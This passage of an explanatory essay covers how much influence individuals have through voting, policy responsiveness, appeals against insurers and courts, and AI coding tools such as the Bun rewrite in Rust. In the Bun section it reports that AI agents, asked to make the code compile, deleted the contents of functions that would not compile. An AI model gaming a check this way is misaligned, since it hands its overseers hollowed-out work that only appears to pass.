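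Election results also fit something near 1/n better than the square-root rule. If each vote were an independent coin flip, percentage margins would be inversely proportional to the square root of the electorate's size, so large states would have much closer elections than small ones. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on state results in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They modelled the margin as proportional to n raised to a power and estimated that power at −0.16, whereas the square-root rule requires −0.5. Legislative elections in the United States and national elections in Europe also gave powers closer to zero than to −0.5.

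The coin model fails because voters' choices shift together. A recession or a scandal moves opinion across a region or country, and a larger electorate does not average out that shift. To test this explanation, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swing from congressional district results and randomly grouped the districts into artificial states. The power was then −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the coin model predicts.

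### One vote for president

In an American presidential election, each state has a number of electoral votes, which nearly always go as a block to the candidate who wins the state. A person's vote is decisive only if her state is otherwise tied and its electoral votes decide the presidency. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated both probabilities from state forecasts made a week before the 2008 election and multiplied them. The average voter had an estimated 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

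The chance that one vote decides a US presidential election depends heavily on the year and the state. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin) puts it at about 1 in 10 million for 1992, varying roughly tenfold between states. On the eve of the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) published estimates by Pierre-Antoine Kremp of 1 in a million for New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 2 million for Pennsylvania, and 1 in a billion or less for the safest states. Gelman considers the estimates near one in a million fairly solid and those near one in a billion speculative.

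Counting errors do not reduce these chances to zero. A single vote may never visibly settle an election with millions of ballots, but it can push the count past the threshold for a recount or a lawsuit. Ord explains that one vote then has the same total influence, spread over many possible margins. At each of these margins, it slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning.

A vote can also matter without changing who takes office. Gelman mentions that it could change who wins the national popular vote, or whether newspapers round the result to 50–50 or 51–49. Either could affect how large a mandate the winner seems to have. But a voter with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election can't reliably achieve her goal by voting. By the definition of control used earlier, an individual voter has some influence over who governs but practically no control.

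### Power that decisiveness misses

In an election that one candidate wins by 60% to 40%, nobody's vote is decisive, yet the majority got the government it chose. Critics therefore say that decisiveness is the wrong measure of people's influence. People steer collective decisions together by forming coalitions, setting agendas, persuading one another and threatening to remove those in office.

Gelman shows in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* that, in a simple model where people vote at random, the best size of bloc for its own members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters. In an electorate of a million, that is 1,400 people who take a majority vote among themselves and then all vote the same way. Each member has about a 1 in 47 chance of deciding what the bloc does, and the bloc decides the election 84% of the time, so each member has a 1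 in 56 chance of deciding the election, compared with 1 in 1,250 without the bloc. The chance for each voter outside the bloc drops to about 1 in 3,300, and the average for the whole electorate falls. Real people don't vote at random, so no bloc of 1,400 controls elections in a real city of a million, but the example shows how organised people can gain at the expense of unorganised ones even when everybody has one vote.

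Control of the agenda can matter even more. Suppose a tenants' association has three members and money for one project. Their orders of preference are:

- Ana: boiler, windows, roof
- Ben: windows, roof, boiler
- Cara: roof, boiler, windows

In a vote between two projects, the boiler beats the windows, the windows beat the roof, and the roof beats the boiler, each time by two votes to one. If the association votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, whichever project enters last will win. Ana has one vote in three like the others, but if she sets the order, she can choose the result, provided the others vote for the project they prefer in each round. She can get her boiler by scheduling the windows against the roof first.

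People can increase their influence on an election by persuading others. Someone in Pennsylvania in 2016 who persuaded 1,000 people who would otherwise have stayed at home to vote for her candidate had roughly 1,000 times the effect of her own vote, or a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing who became president. Voters can also influence policy before an election, for example if a government drops an unpopular tax because it fears losing the next one.

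These are good reasons to doubt that decisiveness captures the power of voters as a group, but they offer less reassurance to an individual. Few people can win over 1,000 others or set an agenda. A member of a large coalition still has to influence its goals, so she faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Organisation can raise her chances a great deal, as the bloc shows, but only if her group will pursue her goal.

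### Gilens and Page on who gets the policies they want

Political scientists can test the influence of groups by comparing what people want with what governments do. The best-known attempt is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used as a stand-in for economic elites. They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against the change.

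They then ran a regression, which estimates how closely each of these three things goes with the outcome when the other two stay fixed:

adoption = a + b₁(middle-income support) + b₂(affluent support) + b₃(interest-group balance)

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. On its own, middle-income support predicted adoption fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When affluent support and interest groups were added to the equation, its coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent support and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average Americans have "only a minuscule, near-zero, statistically non-significant impact upon public policy" (quoted in Econlib, 2014). They found this more striking because they had measured ordinary citizens' preferences more directly than the other two influences.

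Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence on policy. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their levels of support was 0.78. With predictors this closely correlated, a regression relies on the relatively few cases where they differ, and small measurement errors can shift estimated influence from one group to the other. Bashir (2015) reanalysed the data and argued that the model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens by a wide margin. The full model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines whether a policy passes.

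Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the affluent and the middle-income group were on the same side of about 90% of the questions and differed on the other 185. The affluent got what they wanted on 53% of those 185, and the middle-income group on 47%. Many of the disagreements were small, with opinion in the two groups about 11 points apart on average.

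Peter Enns added in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that the groups can support policies to different degrees and still rank them in the same order. Suppose that 70%, 50% and 30% of the affluent support three proposals, and that 60%, 40% and 20% of the middle support them. A government that adopts the most popular proposal first will please both groups, whichever one it listens to. Enns found that policy ended up roughly where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle and ignored the affluent.

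Studies from Europe make it harder to dismiss Gilens and Page altogether. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, in *Not Just Money* (2021), found that German policy from 1980 to 2013 followed the preferences of higher social classes more closely than those of lower ones. Schakel, in *Unequal Policy Responsiveness in the Netherlands* (2021), found a similar bias towards people with high incomes. Private money plays a much smaller part in campaigns in both countries than in the United States, so campaign finance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But like Gilens and Page, these studies compare opinions with outcomes, and they have the same difficulty separating the influence of groups that usually agree.

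### Getting a policy and causing it

Much of this dispute is about the difference between getting the policy one wants and causing it. If the American government had followed only the preferences of the affluent on all 1,779 questions, middle-income Americans would still have got the policy they wanted about 90% of the time, without influencing any decision. The same would be true of the affluent if the government had followed only the middle. We therefore can't learn which group influenced policy from the questions on which they agreed.

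The 185 disagreements are more informative. A government that always obeyed the affluent would have sided with them on all 185, but it did so on about 98. This is strong evidence against the popular reading of Gilens and Page, in which the rich always get their way, but much weaker evidence that middle-income people have power. An industry lobby or a blocking minority in the Senate could have decided many of these cases, and whichever group agreed with it would have counted as the winner. Most proposals for change also fail in Washington, so a group that opposes change will often get its way without doing anything.

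Average citizens could thus be like the minister in the last section whose department would have acted the same way whatever she ordered. They get most of what they want, but if this depends on the affluent wanting it too, they are lucky and don't control the result. To show that average citizens influence policy, a researcher would need to find cases in which their opinions changed while those of the affluent and interest groups did not, and check whether policy followed. Causation can also run the other way, since politicians and campaigns try to persuade the public to want what they already plan to do.

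Gilens and Page's critics are more convincing on how often ordinary Americans get the policies they want. But Gilens and Page have a point that getting a policy because powerful people also want it is a poor substitute for influence. Steering capacity depends on how much policy would change if middle-income Americans alone wanted something different, and neither side's evidence settles that.

### Whether people think they have a say

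Political scientists use surveys to measure political efficacy, the belief that one can affect politics. The largest recent comparison is by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, which surveyed 33 of its member countries in 2025. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that, on average, 31% of people felt that their political system lets people like them have a say in what the government does, and 52% did not. Switzerland, at 65%, was the only country where more than half felt they had a say. On average, 40% were confident in their own ability to take part in politics.

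Yet 68% thought that voting has a moderate or significant influence on what governments do. Far fewer expected this much of other methods:

| Action by "people like you" | Share who see moderate or significant influence |
|---|---|
| Voting in an election | 68% |
| Creating or signing a petition | 43% |
| Striking | 43% |
| Joining a public consultation | 39% |
| Protesting | 37% |
| Contacting a politician | 35% |

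People can believe both that voting matters and that they have little say. An election lets voters collectively replace a government, but it doesn't let each voter say which of its policies she objects to. The OECD's *Trust in government* suggests that voting alone is "no longer sufficient" for people to feel heard. The survey can't show that voting was once sufficient, because it began in 2021 and the answers have hardly changed since.

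About 21% of respondents said that lack of time keeps people like them from having a say, and 19% said lack of money, but 40% said that elected officials don't care what people like them want. If that 40% are right, giving officials stronger reasons to listen would help these people more than having more free time or better information.

These perceptions may be wrong. The OECD says perception surveys record how people receive and interpret government action compared with their expectations. It suggests that better education and digital media have led people to expect more of a voice, so they may feel less heard without having lost any influence. People also tend to feel more influential when their own side is in power. People who feel they have a say are 47 percentage points more likely to trust their government, but this doesn't show which feeling produces the other.

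People's perceptions of their influence affect their capacity to steer outcomes, because those who think they have no influence are less likely to try to use what they have. These perceptions may also reflect real differences between institutions. Swiss voters are unusually confident in their influence, plausibly because they decide many questions directly in referendums, though a comparison with one country can't rule out other explanations.

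### Low influence or falling influence

A single voter's chance of deciding an election has fallen over the long run because electorates have grown. Americans cast about 1.5 million votes for president in 1836 and about 158 million in 2020. If the chance of deciding an election is roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes cast, the average voter's chance fell about a hundredfold. Changes in how close elections are do not seem to have offset this. *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College* (Geruso and Spears, 2020) modelled elections back to 1836 and found that the system tended to produce very close results throughout. It put the current chance that 7,500 ballots or fewer in a single state will decide the presidency at more than 1 in 40.

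However, this decline is a poor measure of lost steering capacity. Part of the growth in the electorate came from giving the vote to women and black Americans, who previously had no chance of casting a decisive vote. A decisive vote has also become more valuable as it has become less likely. As Ord notes, the total benefit of a better government grows with the number of people it governs, so the expected benefit of one vote to everyone need not shrink. It may even have grown, because a modern state can do far more than the American government of 1836. A voter who helps to steer an organisation gains some leverage when that organisation becomes more capable, whereas a tenant gains none when her landlord's software improves.

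The evidence on policy shows no decline in average citizens' influence. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, praised Gilens and Page's study in The Daily Princetonian's *Study reveals that average citizens wield minimal political power* (2014), but was puzzled that they had found no trend, because he expected rising economic inequality to have made matters worse over 30 years. The policy questions they studied stop in 2002, so the study doesn't cover the period since.

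Surveys of efficacy come closest to showing a decline, at least in the United States. In the American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys, about three in ten people in the 1950s agreed that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". Around four in ten or more have agreed in most of the surveys since the late 1960s, with large swings from one election to the next. Answers from before and after 1988 aren't perfectly comparable, because from that year people could also say that they neither agreed nor disagreed.

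Much of that change came between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, the years of Vietnam and Watergate. Americans as a whole came to feel that they had less of a say during this period, even though the Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave millions of black southerners an effective vote for the first time.

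## Individuals facing organisations

People deal with employers, banks, landlords and insurers far more often than they vote. In *Power and the Structure of Society* (1974) and *The Asymmetric Society* (1982), the American sociologist James Coleman argued that dealings between a person and an organisation increasingly replace dealings between two people. He called the organisations "corporate actors", a term that covers governments, trade unions and associations as well as companies. Woodslane, a distributor of the 1982 book, describes the result as a growing asymmetry between individuals and the organisations they deal with every day.

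An organisation consists of positions that different people can fill in turn. If a tenant with a broken boiler rents from a man who lives downstairs, the landlord may forget what he promised or get tired of arguing. A company with thousands of flats has a record of every earlier complaint, pays staff to answer new ones and writes its own lease. If the employee handling the tenant's complaint resigns, another takes over. The tenant has to do everything herself, in the evenings, so she has less information, time and money than the company, even if she is more capable than anyone who works there.

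Coleman also stressed that organisations get their rights and resources from people, who hand them over to achieve things together. Individuals can therefore lose power without any other individual gaining it.

Coleman used the parties to court cases as one historical measure. The legal scholar Marc Galanter later gave figures of this kind for the federal courts. His article *Planet of the APs* (Galanter, 2006) calls organisations "artificial persons", or APs. About 40% of federal civil cases in 1970 involved a human suing an artificial person, and the share was about 60% by 2005, according to the University at Buffalo School of Law, which hosted the lecture on which the article is based.

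These figures fit Coleman's claim that a growing share of people's disputes are with organisations. They don't show that individuals are losing, since in each of these cases a person managed to take an organisation to court. Federal courts also hear only a small part of American civil litigation. Most of it is in state courts, where the organisation is often the one suing, over unpaid debts or rent.

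Knight (2022), in *When Corporations Are People*, analysed Wall Street Journal and New York Times articles from 1890 to 1934. Over that period, journalists increasingly wrote about businesses as if they could act and speak, especially in stories about labour, regulation and railways. This helps to date a change in how people thought about organisations, but it doesn't measure how much power the organisations had.

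### Why repeat players have an advantage

In an earlier article, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter explained why organisations tend to do well in court even when judges are fair. He distinguished "repeat players", who have many similar cases, from "one-shotters", who have only one. A large landlord can rewrite its lease after each dispute it loses. Its lawyers already know the law, the court staff and the usual price of a settlement, and it spreads their cost over many cases. It also benefits from a reputation for fighting because future opponents will hear about it, while the tenant will probably never need such a reputation.

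A repeat player can also spread its risk across many cases. Suppose that 100 tenants each have a 50% chance of winning $5,000 from the same landlord. If all 100 cases went to trial, the landlord would expect to pay $250,000, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than $50,000. Each tenant would get either $5,000 or nothing, and might still owe her lawyer. If every tenant would rather have $1,500 for certain, the landlord can settle all the cases for a total of $150,000, which is $100,000 less than it would expect to pay at trial.

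Repeat players can even change the rules. They can settle the cases that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones they expect to win, whereas a tenant has no reason to turn down a good settlement for the sake of future tenants. *Corporate Power and Its Discontents* (Berk, 2006) gives an example from American railways. Creditors used to go to court to remove the managers of a railway that had defaulted on its bonds. In 1884, managers of the Wabash Railway asked a federal court to take the company into receivership before it defaulted, and to appoint them as the receivers. The court agreed, and this became standard practice over the next two decades.

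Companies also made heavy use of the Fourteenth Amendment, which the United States adopted in 1868 largely to protect former slaves. d'Errico quotes Supreme Court justice Hugo Black as saying that, of the cases in which the Court applied the amendment during the first fifty years after its adoption, fewer than one in 200 invoked it to protect black Americans, while more than half sought its protection for corporations.

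The size of the stronger party's advantage in an ordinary case is less clear. *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead*, a study of state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970, found that stronger parties had a small advantage, partly because they were better at litigation. Records of decided cases probably understate the advantage, because they leave out weaker parties, such as tenants, who settled for little or never sued. Galanter compared the courts to referees in a basketball game between two equally talented teams, one six feet tall and the other seven. The taller team doesn't cheat and sometimes loses, but it does better over the long run. He thought the inequality was increasing.

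### Who gets a lawyer

Galanter's evidence for this included the market for lawyers. The number of practising lawyers in the United States nearly tripled between 1970 and 2005, and most of the growth was in firms that work for organisations. *Marketing Legal Assistance* (Chambliss, 2019) cites census data in which law firms' receipts from individuals fell by 10% from 2007 to 2012, while their total receipts rose. *Legal Market Landscape Report* (Henderson, 2018), written for the State Bar of California, describes a profession that had split into two segments, with lawyers who serve ordinary people struggling to earn a living.

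The financial crisis came in the middle of those five years, so spending may have fallen partly because households were short of money. Some people could also have found cheaper help, such as online companies that sell legal documents, but most seem to get no professional help at all. Baxter cites a survey in which 66% of American adults had at least one civil legal problem within 18 months, and lawyers helped with 16% of the problems that the researchers followed up. In a study of 152 urban courts that Chambliss cites, at least one side had no lawyer in 76% of civil cases outside family law.

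Price is only part of the explanation. Chambliss notes that many people don't recognise their problem as a legal one, and that many turn down legal help even when it is free.

Engstrom and Stone describe how motoring clubs, banks, unions and homeowners' associations once provided legal services to ordinary Americans, until the organised bar took these groups to court and destroyed most of the system. In Galanter's terms, a motoring club that handled thousands of similar cases was a repeat player on its members' side.

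### Do people lose when organisations win?

Dan-Cohen (2006), in *In (Faint) Praise of the Large APs*, accepted much of Galanter's description but asked whether it was bad news. If a rich woman wins a lawsuit against a poor man, she gains, but if AT&T wins against him, the benefit may go to wealthy shareholders or to pension savers, employees or customers. Organisations can also oppose one another. A union or a government agency has many of the same advantages in court as a company, and can use them on behalf of people with little money.

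Dan-Cohen adds that the law may treat organisations more strictly than people. Overriding a person's rights for the general good sacrifices that person, but companies have rights only because those rights serve human purposes, so legislators can restrict a company's rights more readily. The state has some reason to respect a lease that two people negotiated, but when a company gives every tenant the same printed terms, the lease is more like a regulation, and the legislature might as well rewrite it. Berk's history supports this argument by tracing the power of American corporations to decisions by courts and legislatures.

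He also thinks that people now get justice from organisations. An insurance official who decides a claim follows written rules, and greed can't motivate her because the money isn't hers. Far more people can get a decision from a claims department than from a court, although he admits that this justice seems "shakier and of a more dubious quality". He presents all these points as possibilities that depend on the facts. He worries most that companies will use their political influence to block the reforms that would make their dominance harmless.

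Dan-Cohen's argument about AT&T is about whether people end up better off, not whether they can steer outcomes. If a tenant's pension fund owns shares in the company she rents from, she gains a little when the company saves money on repairs, but that doesn't help her get the boiler fixed. Whether an organisation's power adds to her own depends on whom it answers to, and whether she can leave, complain or sue.

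A housing co-operative answers to its tenants, although each has only one vote, while a landlord company answers to its shareholders. A company's tenant can move out, but moving is expensive and achieves little if the next landlord uses the same lease. Complaints and lawsuits work only if somebody can make the company respond. In 2017, New York City made tenants harder to evict, without reducing the size of landlords, by giving every tenant facing eviction the right to a lawyer. A study had found that this would cost less than the homelessness it prevented.

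### Appealing an insurer's refusal

American health insurance is a good test of Dan-Cohen's reply, because he used an insurance claim as his example and insurers have to report how often they refuse requests.

Suppose a hospital wants to send an elderly woman recovering from a hip operation to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing care and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. She belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, one of the private plans that the US government pays to cover people who are over 65 or disabled. Her insurer must authorise the stay before it will pay. The insurer's contractor refuses to authorise it, perhaps using software that predicts how much care she needs. She or her doctor can then ask the insurer to reconsider, and if it still refuses, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

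Her insurer answers to its shareholders and to the government. It may also be protecting its other members, since paying for care of little value raises everyone's costs. She can change plans only at certain times of year, which doesn't help her while she waits in hospital. She would also struggle to choose a plan. MedCity News (2026) reported that in June 2024, CVS Health refused 80% of requests for stays in long-term care hospitals, while insurers other than the three largest refused 42%. Insurers don't yet have to publish refusal rates for each type of service, so she couldn't have compared them when she signed up. Her best chance of changing the decision is therefore an appeal.

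*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, shows how rarely people appeal. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5% of those refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. More than 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged, and about 91% of all refusals stood.

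Doctors probably appeal the strongest cases, so we can't assume that 80.7% of the unchallenged refusals were also wrong. But if appeals would have reversed even 11% of the unchallenged refusals, the patients who could have won care by appealing but didn't outnumber those who appealed and won. Patients seldom use their formal power to appeal, even though it usually works when they do.

Many people don't know their appeal rights. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which only 40% of insured adults believed they could appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. Another 51% weren't sure. People who need intensive care after a hospital stay are also badly placed to start a dispute, and a successful appeal may come too late to help much.

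In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department published figures for three expensive kinds of care. They appear in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Type of stay | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed on appeal |
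|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The nursing-facility figures show how an insurer could save money from refusals that it doesn't defend on appeal. Of 1,000 refusals, 180 are appealed and 171 of those appeals succeed, so 829 refusals stand. Traditional Medicare paid an average of about $16,000 a stay in 2023. At that price, the insurer avoids paying up to $13.3 million. If all 1,000 patients appealed with the same success rate, it would avoid only $0.8 million. The true saving is smaller, because some patients need other care instead and some refusals are right. The calculation doesn't show that any insurer deliberately refuses care to save money.

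There are more innocent explanations for the reversals. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. KFF also suggests that insurers may give in, as repeat players would be expected to, to avoid the independent reviewer, whose disagreement would lower the plan's official star rating. This would also explain why appeals succeeded more often in Medicare Advantage than in two other types of insurance in 2025, since only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld refusals to an outside reviewer. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans, for people on low incomes, and 43% in the plans that people buy for themselves on the federal government's insurance marketplace.

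It is harder to tell how much automation contributes. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, handled half of all nursing-facility requests. The American Hospital Association reported that naviHealth refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided for themselves, and that 97% of appeals against its refusals succeeded. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* blames algorithms and AI tools. But LeadingAge represents care providers, who have a financial interest in these stays, and the figures compare companies rather than methods. Since 95% of appeals succeeded overall, refusals by people outside naviHealth must have been overturned almost as often. Requiring a human to take part in refusals, as some states have begun to do, might therefore change less than its supporters hope.

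Appeals are rarer still after treatment, when the dispute is over who pays. Insurers on the federal marketplace refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024. Patients appealed against about 263,000 of these refusals, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld roughly two-thirds of those they reconsidered. But these figures are weaker evidence that patients have power they don't use, because only 5% of the reasons insurers gave concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary. Many of the other reasons were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, and the patient may have had nothing to gain by appealing.

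### Signs that the gap is widening

If the gap between individuals and organisations were widening, contesting a decision would be getting more expensive, individuals would be winning less often, or they would have fewer alternatives.

According to Henderson, the cost of contesting a decision has risen for people who need a lawyer. In Medicare Advantage, though, patients and doctors appealed against 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, which suggests appealing has not become harder. Since January 2026, insurers have had to answer ordinary requests within seven days instead of 14. AI tools that draft appeals could reduce the effort further.

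Appeals against health insurers' refusals have had mixed success. More than 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in every year from 2019 to 2024. On the federal marketplace, insurers upheld 59% of the refusals they reconsidered in 2021, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, and 56% in 2023, according to Heath. The share rose to about two-thirds in 2024. This would be a sign of a widening gap between individuals and insurers if it lasted, but some states have left the federal marketplace, so the yearly figures cover different groups of insurers.

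People can also lose more often even when their appeals succeed at the same rate. The number of Medicare Advantage refusals that stood rose from about 2.9 million in 2023 to 3.7 million in 2024, because insurers refused a larger share of requests and patients appealed no more often. The rise may only be a return to normal, since the refusal rate in 2022 was almost as high as in 2024.

Refusal rates can mislead too. In 2024, the insurer UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both refused about 127 requests for every 1,000 members. KFF reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of ordinary requests in 2025, but this may not be an increase from 7.7%, because the new figure weights each insurer by its number of members. That gives more influence to companies like UnitedHealth,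 which receive few requests per member and refuse a large share of them.

Alternatives can disappear when organisations control the channels that people use to challenge them. Fixed, a Californian start-up founded in 2013, let drivers dispute a parking ticket by uploading a photo of it. They paid a quarter of the fine if they won and nothing if they lost. According to Chambliss, so many drivers used it that city agencies commissioned a technical block to keep the company off their ticket websites. Drivers could still contest a ticket themselves, but they could no longer do it by just uploading a photo to Fixed.

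## How far AI extends one person's reach

If AI lets one person do what used to take an organisation, individuals may be catching up with organisations. The best-documented case comes from software. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He was the only engineer supervising the roughly 50 automated workflows that did the work, using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

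Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each kind of Zig code, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth corrected them.

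The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of it worked at first, and most of the remaining time went to fixing roughly 16,000 compiler errors and hundreds of failing test files. Early on, the copies of Claude overwrote one another's work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they deleted the contents of functions that wouldn't compile. He solved such problems by changing the instructions rather than repairing the code himself.

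The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before Sumner adopted it. It still broke 19 things that used to work, all of which the team has since fixed, but it also fixed 128 older bugs. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code, its coding tool, since June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. When he wrote on 19 July, Bun's users could still get the Rust version only as a preview.

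Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the story. He also had advantages that few people have. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. He knew the code thoroughly because he had written the first version of Bun alone in a year, before such tools existed. Above all, he had a test suite with more than a million checks, which showed the agents whether each piece worked. Someone with a vaguer goal would have to judge the agents' work herself.

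Even so, AI extended Sumner's steering capacity in a way that hours saved don't measure, because he can now revise his 2021 choice of programming language for Bun. That choice had been practically irreversible for a project of Bun's size. He says his team would never have given up a year to change it, and would have gone on fixing the same kinds of bugs.

### From writing code to having users

Sumner needed only to make the new code do what the old code did. Most programmers also need somebody to want their program. AI may increase their output of code much more than it improves outcomes, such as problems solved or users served.

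Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of AI's boost to writing code carries through to released software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer observed exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year might be using AI undetected. Both had to be active on the matching date, since people often adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To estimate the effect, they compared each developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after that date with the developer's own earlier average, then subtracted the match's change from the adopter's.

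The table shows results for three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write code while she watches, and autonomous agents work alone on a task she assigns. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
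| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues add the separate effects together to get their headline figures of roughly 180% more commits and 30% more releases. No single group of developers showed the whole increase, because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other figures come from 2025 adopters. The releases figure leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Releases rose by 29% among people who took up Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who took up OpenAI's Codex.

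The developers chose whether to use AI, so something else about them could explain part of the gain. Demirer and colleagues checked this by applying the same method to two coding tools without AI, and found much smaller effects. But they also cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised code contributions by only 3.6%. That figure is hard to compare with Demirer and colleagues' estimate, because they look only at people who took up a particular tool and average their percentage gains.

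To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage multiplies its output by G and human effort stays the same, the next stage multiplies its own output by

G′ = (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The numbers in the formula come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3. From this, the formula gives multipliers of 1.55 for files, 1.30 for commits and, three stages later, 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. Even with unlimited code from AI, the formula gives only about 9% more releases.

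Supervised agents raised releases by more than twice that, so if the model is right, they must help with later stages too. Somebody still has to review the changes, test the product and decide when it is ready. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says some of the remaining bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that AI does badly. These bottlenecks could disappear as the tools improve.

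Getting people to use the software may be harder. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new programs in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome extension store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four stores, and a growing share had almost no users. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. The figures also leave out software that companies write for internal use, and a program someone writes for herself can meet her needs even if nobody downloads it.

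### Firms of one person

A person who works alone doesn't have to coordinate with colleagues, so she might gain more from AI than a team would. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that applications to start one-person businesses in the United States have risen more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from businesses likely to hire have stayed roughly flat. Nearly half of the growth came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology and finance, which fits the idea that AI is replacing the first few employees. But a weak job market in those industries could also explain it, if people are starting businesses because they can't find jobs.

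An application to start a business is also only a statement of intent. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) describes a different problem with figures for businesses already operating. Until 2022, the US Census Bureau assumed that any business above certain revenue thresholds must have employees. When it raised the thresholds, the count of high-earning solo businesses jumped.

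Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* covers start-ups that use the company's software to track who owns their shares. About 36% of those founded in 2025 had a single founder, up from 31% a year earlier. That proportion has doubled in ten years, so part of the rise came before today's AI tools. Very small firms could also reach huge numbers of people before those tools. WhatsApp had 55 founders and employees and 450 million monthly users when Facebook bought it, according to PYMNTS's *Honey, I Shrunk the Unicorn*.

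Solo founders still receive a disproportionately small share of venture capital, according to Walker (2025) in *VCs Don't Like Solo Founders but Should They*. If AI lets one person build what used to take ten, investors either don't believe it yet or think building the product was never the hardest part.

### Help with legal disputes

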